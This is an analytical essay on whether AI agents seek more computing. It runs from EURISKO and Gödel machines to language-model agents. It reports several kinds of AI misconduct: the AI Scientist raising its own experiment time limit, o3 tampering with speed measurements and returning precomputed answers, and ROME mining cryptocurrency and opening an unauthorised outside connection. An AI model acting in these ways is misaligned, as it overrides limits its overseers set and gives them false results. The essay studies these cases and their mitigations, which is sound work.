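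A rule in EURISKO could get more processor time by raising its rating. According to LessWrong's article on the program, one heuristic inserted its own name as the creator of other useful heuristics, which would have led EURISKO to use it more often. The article gives few details, and the heuristic could have gained only a larger share of the same computer's time. Still, this required no understanding of computers, only that EURISKO could modify its rules and gave credit to their creators.

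EURISKO is also a clear case of a program that lacked the necessary competence. Lenat stored its control structure in a form it could edit, hoping it would improve its own code. Every attempt produced bugs, which Lenat attributes partly to the program's poor grasp of programming. A more capable program might have succeeded, because EURISKO was already able to edit its own code.

An agent with an optimal metalevel policy or a bounded-optimal program can't acquire a faster computer if none of its available actions lead to one. The agents in the formal models are optimal by definition, so weakness can't explain why they didn't seek more computing.

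The two explanations also imply different results if someone made a classical program stronger and changed nothing else. According to its specification, a stronger MGSS2 would search more positions and play better Othello, but it would still choose only among legal moves. If weakness were the whole reason, a sufficiently capable MGSS2 should start looking for a better processor.

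## What happens when an agent can act on the machine it runs on?

Other researchers have designed or built agents that can take more kinds of action than MGSS2. Some can rewrite their own code, buy processor time or edit the file that sets a time limit. Several of these agents did get more computing, though not always because they had worked out that it would help.

### A machine that needs a proof

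Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is worthwhile. One part of the program acts on the world. The other searches for proofs about the whole program, including the proof searcher. It starts with a set of axioms that cover:

- how each instruction changes the contents of the machine's memory
- the cost of each instruction and each outward action
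- the program's own initial code
- whatever the designer knows about how the environment will respond
- the utility function the machine is to maximise

A typical utility function is the total reward the machine expects over the rest of its life:

$$u(s,Env) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\Big[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau)\ \Big|\ s, Env\Big]$$

where $s$ is the state of the machine, $Env$ the state of its environment, $\mu$ the probability distribution of the environment's responses, $t$ the present time, $T$ the end of the machine's life and $r(\tau)$ the reward at time $\tau$. The machine makes a rewrite only if it can prove that

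$$u(\text{rewrite now}) > u(\text{keep running the present program})$$

The present program would go on looking for other rewrites, so the right-hand side includes the value of anything better it might find later. The machine therefore doesn't automatically take the first improvement it finds. It also needn't calculate either side exactly. For example, if a short rewrite would double the speed of part of the proof searcher, it may be easy to prove that the rewrite is worth the moment it takes.

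The classical agents ended the regress of reasoning about reasoning with a procedure that never examined itself. A Gödel machine can examine and replace its top-level procedure, but it can't use an improvement that it can't prove to be one. Schmidhuber accepts this limit, which follows from Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic has true statements it can't prove. In practice, a machine with limited time and memory will also miss improvements whose proofs are too long.

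The initial proof searcher divides its time among proof-writing programs by giving each program $w$ a probability $P(w)$ and running it for up to $2^i P(w)$ steps in phase $i$. Suppose the useful program has a probability of 1/1000 and needs 1,000 steps. The program first gets enough time in phase 20, by which point the search may have taken about 2.1 million steps, not counting the time to undo failed attempts. If the machine rewrote its searcher to give that program a probability of 1/100, the search would succeed by phase 17, after at most about 260,000 steps. Schmidhuber expects rewrites of this kind to be more common than ones that abandon proof search.

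The hardware advances the clock and writes the inputs from the environment, and no rewrite can change either. The machine therefore can't gain time by setting its clock back.

### Ten years spent on a faster computer

Schmidhuber sees no reason why a Gödel machine shouldn't add to its own hardware. In his example, a machine that will last 100 years might prove that it should spend ten of them building faster computers from the physical resources around it.

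Suppose the machine earns nothing while it builds, and afterwards earns reward in proportion to its speed. Building a computer $k$ times as fast pays if

$$(T-10)\,k > T$$

With 100 years to live, the machine gains if the new computer is more than about 11% faster. With 20 years, the new computer must be more than twice as fast, and with 12 years, more than six times as fast. The agent with three decision procedures faced the same calculation when it could buy a faster machine, but here the agent has all the information it needs. The formal set-up keeps the rules of the original hardware fixed, so strictly speaking the new computers would be part of the environment, like the second computer that an agent on a fixed machine could use.

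A Gödel machine also represents how long it will keep running, which none of the classical specifications did. Its utility function allows for actions that extend its life. Another of Schmidhuber's examples is a robot that needs a litre of petrol an hour and earns reward in proportion to its lifetime. Because its designer has made survival the goal, the robot has to look for hidden fuel depots.

The same knowledge can lead a machine to give up computing. If repeating one simple action as fast as possible earns the most reward, the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. An agent that understands its own computing will seek more of it only if more computing helps it reach its goal.

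Schmidhuber proves theorems about the design but reports no experiments. The paper shows that one can specify an agent that weighs the cost of its computation and would, in the right circumstances, acquire more of it, but it leaves open whether a real machine could find the proofs in time to use them.

### Saving energy as a motive

Omohundro predicted that advanced agents would develop a drive for efficiency whether or not anyone intended it. In *Resource-Bounded Machines are Motivated to be Effective, Efficient, and Curious* (2013), Steunebrink, Koutník, Schmidhuber and colleagues recommend building in such a drive. They identify three basic resources and, for each, an activity that brings in more of it.

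| Resource | Using less of it | Activity that obtains more |
|---|---|---|
| Energy (including memory) | Efficiency | Work |
| Input from the world | Learning | Play |
| Time | Effectiveness | Dream |

An agent works when a user gives it goals. When it has no goals or doesn't know how to reach them, it plays by exploring under supervision. It dreams while disconnected from the world, processing what it has stored and making its skills faster.

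Steunebrink and colleagues insist that the agent measure time by an outside clock instead of counting its own processor cycles. An outside clock lets the agent tell a fast processor from a slow one, which it can't do by counting cycles. They list running a known solution on a faster processor as one way to use less time.

The scheme has been applied to AERA, an architecture for general-purpose agents. AERA stores its knowledge as small executable models, and it can translate a reliable chain of them into faster compiled code and move the originals to disk. This saves time and working memory but uses more disk space, which is worthwhile if time is the most valuable of the three. Compiling also takes time, so if it takes 20 seconds and saves 5 milliseconds per use, the agent has to use the compiled code 4,000 times to make up the time spent compiling.

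AERA therefore represents much about its own computing, and the proposal would give it a reason to improve that computing. The paper has much less on how AERA could acquire more resources. The table lists work as the way to get more energy, but work just means pursuing a user's goals, and the paper doesn't explain how this would bring in energy. It also mentions copying the agent's software to a second computer that could do the playing and dreaming. This would clearly give the agent more computing power, but Steunebrink and colleagues raise it only in a footnote, to point out that keeping the copies synchronised is difficult.

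A working prototype of AERA existed, but its results were still unpublished. AERA's developers devised the compiling mechanism to help the system handle larger problems, and a motive for using it was proposed later. The agent also lacked the curiosity that the scheme requires.

### Programs that buy processor time

In a computational market, buying more computing is an ordinary action for a program. Mark Miller and K. Eric Drexler proposed in 1988 that programs should trade processor time, memory and services with one another. Spawn, a system that Carl Waldspurger and colleagues described in 1992, ran such a market on a network of workstations. It auctioned time on idle machines to programs that users had funded. The highest bidder won and paid the second-highest bid.

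The value of computation is a natural basis for a program's bids. The earlier route planner halves the gap between its route and a perfect one every ten seconds, so its first four ten-second slices are worth 50, 25, 12.5 and 6.25 points. If a point is worth one credit and a rival bids 10 credits for every slice, the planner wins the first three slices, pays 30 credits and stops with a route worth 87.5 points. If the rival leaves and the price falls to 1 credit, the planner buys six slices in total.

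A bidding program of this kind seeks more computing whenever it estimates that the next slice of processor time is worth the price. It can do this with very little self-knowledge, without a description of the processor or a theory of why processors are useful. Its funds limit how much it can take. In Spawn, the funds came from users. In the broader market that Miller and Drexler had in mind, a program could also earn money by selling a service and spend it on processor time, so a successful program could grow.

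The designer fixed the price of computation for the classical agents, but in a market the price depends on the bidders. In a second-price auction, a program can't lower what it pays by bidding less than a slice is worth to it, but it could gain by persuading its rival not to bid. A designer who lets capable programs bid has to consider this possibility.

EURISKO had no currency, but its ratings served a similar purpose. One heuristic got credit for other rules' discoveries through an edit that raised its rating. The edit didn't require EURISKO's records of its own computing.

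Schmidhuber calls EURISKO's approach "human-assisted" and "non-autonomous", and groups it with learning systems that don't require a proof of each change. A Gödel machine would have had to prove that the false credit raised its utility. But if its designer had defined utility as credit, that proof might have been short. The machine would be safer if credit came only through hardware-protected inputs, because it couldn't award itself credit by editing its memory.

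### Agents that have read about computers

Protos had an estimate of how long each subproblem would take but no information about the processor that solved it. Language-model agents often have information about the machine they run on but only a poor estimate of how long a subproblem will take.

A language model is trained on text about processors, cloud services, electricity bills and prices before anyone gives it a task. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes some of the more specialised training material for ROME, an agent discussed below. ROME's developers drew on more than 20,000 software repositories and on developer forum exchanges about debugging and system administration. They also built simulated file systems, billing systems and online shops, in which models practised finding products and placing orders.

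The designer of a classical agent could keep it ignorant of hardware by leaving hardware out of its world model. That is hard to do with a language model, because nobody writes its world model entry by entry. A language model's broad knowledge also reduces its need for trial and error. The agent in the earlier example had to try "action 17" several times to learn that the action doubled its speed. With information from the manual, a language model may be able to predict what a command does before first using it.

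But a model that can explain how to rent a graphics processor may not know which processors it runs on, how busy they are or who pays for them. In Fan and colleagues' exams, several models were poor at judging where their reasoning tokens would do the most good. A model can therefore know how to obtain more computing while having only a vague idea of how much it would help.

Whether a model can use this knowledge depends on which actions it can take. A model that only answers questions can describe how to change a time limit, but an agent with permission to edit files and run programs can change it, even if nobody listed "change the time limit" as an action.

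### A time limit that the agent could edit

The Japanese company Sakana AI and academic colleagues built such an agent to automate machine learning research. *The AI Scientist* (2024) describes the system, which has the same name as the paper. It generates an idea, changes an experiment's code with a programming assistant, runs the experiment, then writes a paper about it and reviews the paper.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about unexpected behaviour in AI systems, includes an account from the developers of the AI Scientist. The researchers had set a two-hour limit on experiments. When experiments took too long, the AI Scientist changed the limit to four hours instead of making its code faster. On another occasion it wrote a script that relaunched itself.

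The longer limit would have given the system more computing for its experiments. The limit didn't apply to the language model that was choosing what to do, so the edit gave the model no extra time to think. To make the edit, the model had to recognise that the limit had stopped the experiment and find the number that set it, but it didn't need to represent its own computing.

An ordinary explanation for the edit is that programmers often raise a time limit when a job fails to finish, and the model had probably seen many examples. Its task was to change code until the experiment ran, and the limit was in code it could change. It may have treated the two-hour limit as a default setting, without recognising that the researchers wanted to restrict its use of their machines.

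The researchers could have given the agent a reason to leave its time limit alone by assigning a cost to computing time. Suppose a finished experiment is worth 10 points and needs three hours, but the agent has a two-hour limit. If computing time has no cost, raising the limit takes a few seconds and gains 10 points. If each hour costs 4 points, finishing would cost 12, so the agent should leave the limit alone and either speed up the code or drop the experiment. A limit doesn't constrain an agent that can change it, but a cost would still count against a longer run after the limit was removed, provided the agent couldn't change the cost too. MGSS2 couldn't change its own cost of computation.

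The script that relaunched itself is harder to interpret as an attempt to gain anything. Running more copies of a program uses more processor time, but a simple programming error can make a script start copies of itself.

Dharna and colleagues chose their anecdotes because they were surprising, and left out most tests staged to provoke bad behaviour. The collection is good evidence that these things happen without anyone trying to elicit them, but it can't be used to estimate how often they happen.

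### Tampering with the stopwatch

Some tasks score an agent on how fast its code runs. The agent can raise its score by making the code faster or by interfering with the measurement.

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports several cases of interference. Most of its examples involve o3, an OpenAI reasoning model released that year. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. Its program looked up and returned the right answer, which the scoring software had already computed. It also prevented the software from measuring its real running time, so it seemed to finish almost instantly.

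METR calls all such ways of getting a high score without solving the problem "reward hacking". An early version of o3 did this in 0.7% of runs on one broad set of tasks. On a second set, which tests AI research skills, reward hacking was more than 43 times as common, which implies a rate of over 30%, and on one task o3 eventually did it in every run. These figures include every kind of cheating METR found, not only tampering with the clock. In the second set, the model could read the whole scoring program, which made cheating easier and may have suggested the idea. Those tasks may also have been harder.

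Follow-up work found similar behaviour. In *Reproducing METR's RE-bench reward hacking results*, another language model judged that o3 had cheated in all ten runs of a task to speed up training. *Hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* reports that its detector classed, on average, 30% of a model's solutions as reward hacks on GSO, a benchmark on which models try to speed up existing software.

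Here o3 interfered with a record of how much time its code had used, but it did not get more computing. The code's running time is also separate from the time o3 spends thinking. The case is therefore evidence about how agents treat a measurement of computing, but it is little evidence about whether they want more computing.

Much simpler programs have also beaten a speed test. Dharna and colleagues recount an experiment by Claus Wilke and colleagues, published in 2001, with small programs that copied themselves and evolved. To stop the programs from copying themselves faster, the researchers tested each mutant in isolation and discarded any that was quicker than its parent. Copying speeds rose anyway, because selection had produced programs that recognised the test's inputs and stopped copying during the test, without needing to understand what a test was.

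o3 is different because it had an idea of what its user wanted. After it produced its plan for the graphics task, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. METR contrasts o3 with an older program that learned to exploit a boat-racing game but had no general knowledge from which to work out what its designers wanted.

Even so, o3 may not have reasoned that it should cheat to get a high score. As METR points out, the model receives no reward during an evaluation. It was probably repeating a strategy that had earned reward in training on similar tasks. It might also have seen some tasks as games where unusual solutions are welcome, and on several tasks it consistently said that its actions were what the user wanted. In other runs it searched for stored answers that didn't exist, which looks more like a habit than a plan based on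 the situation.

### Asking an agent not to, or making it impossible

METR found that telling o3 to solve one of the tasks as intended, or not to cheat, had almost no effect, and o3 still planned to cheat in most runs. It planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs when the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences. In *Reproducing METR's RE-bench reward hacking results*, clearer instructions didn't help either, but an instruction with more information about the situation reduced cheating from ten of ten runs to three of ten. The model also showed signs of recognising that it was being tested, so the improvement might not carry over to ordinary use.

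Removing the action worked much better for a controller that learned to steer the plasma in an experimental fusion reactor. Dharna and colleagues quote Martin Riedmiller, who worked on the project, as saying that the controller kept the plasma stable with magnetic coils meant for another purpose. This put so much mechanical strain on the reactor that the physicists asked the team not to do it again. The controller had no information about strain. The team removed those coils from the controller's available actions and retrained it, and it controlled the plasma without them.

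The coils were easy to remove because the controller could do its job with the others. A programming agent has to edit files and run code to do its job, and the same actions let it reach a clock or a time limit. Its designers can still put the scoring software on a separate machine that the agent can't touch, much as Schmidhuber reserves the clock for the hardware. But they have to think of everything that needs this protection, while the designer of MGSS2 only had to list the moves.

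### Mining on the training servers

ROME, a language-model agent built by a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, is the closest of these cases to an agent acquiring resources. The team trained it on tasks in sandboxes, isolated environments meant to contain the agent's actions.

In *Let It Flow*, the developers describe being called together early one morning because a firewall had reported a burst of violations from their training servers. Some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn digital money by doing large numbers of calculations. The team first suspected a configuration error or an intruder. When the alerts recurred in different runs, they compared the times with their training records and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. The logs showed the agent starting the steps that led to the traffic.

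According to the developers, the agent had mined cryptocurrency on graphics processors assigned to it, and had once opened a connection to an outside computer that could bypass some of the network's protections. No prompt had asked for either action, and the tasks didn't require them. The developers call these events "instrumental side effects" of using reinforcement learning to train an agent to use tools. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reports that the developers then tightened the restrictions and changed the training, and that neither the team nor Alibaba immediately answered a request for comment.

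"Instrumental" suggests that the agent wanted money as a means to something else. *The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says the agent had concluded that funds would help it complete its task. Commenters objected that the developers attribute no such reasoning to it. The developers publish none of the agent's reasoning from the episodes and don't report whether runs with mining earned more reward than runs without it.

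One commenter quotes a later statement, attributed to Alibaba, that gives a more innocent explanation. According to the statement, a model was investigating unusually high processor use on a server during a security audit, and simulated a mining program so that there would be a suspicious process to investigate. If that is right, the model based the simulation on its broad knowledge of what a compromised server looks like, and the purpose was not to obtain the proceeds.

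The statement fits poorly with the original report. According to the statement, everything happened inside a strictly isolated sandbox, had no effect outside it, and was detected immediately. In the report, however, the developers described violations outside the sandbox that recurred over several runs and that they at first took for an ordinary security incident. The two accounts might describe different episodes. The statement is also second-hand, so its explanation is possible but not established.

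It is unclear which model did the mining. The developers mention reinforcement learning, which suggests it was ROME, but they describe the incident in a section on preparing training data. Much of that data came from stronger models, including Claude and a large Qwen model, whose recorded work ROME learned to imitate. Some commenters therefore suspect that one of those models was responsible. Others suggested that an employee or an outside attacker had used the agent to mine, though the developers' description of the logs is some evidence against this.

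The agent could also have learned to mine without any purpose. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever an agent did in a successful run, including steps that contributed nothing. If the agent happened to start a miner and then passed the task's tests, training could have made it more likely to mine again, even if it didn't represent its own computing or the value of money.

Mining also uses computing power, and the developers complain that it diverted processors from training and raised their costs. To gain computing power overall, the agent would have had to keep the coins, exchange them for something a cloud provider accepts, rent a machine and move some of its work there. The developers describe none of these steps.
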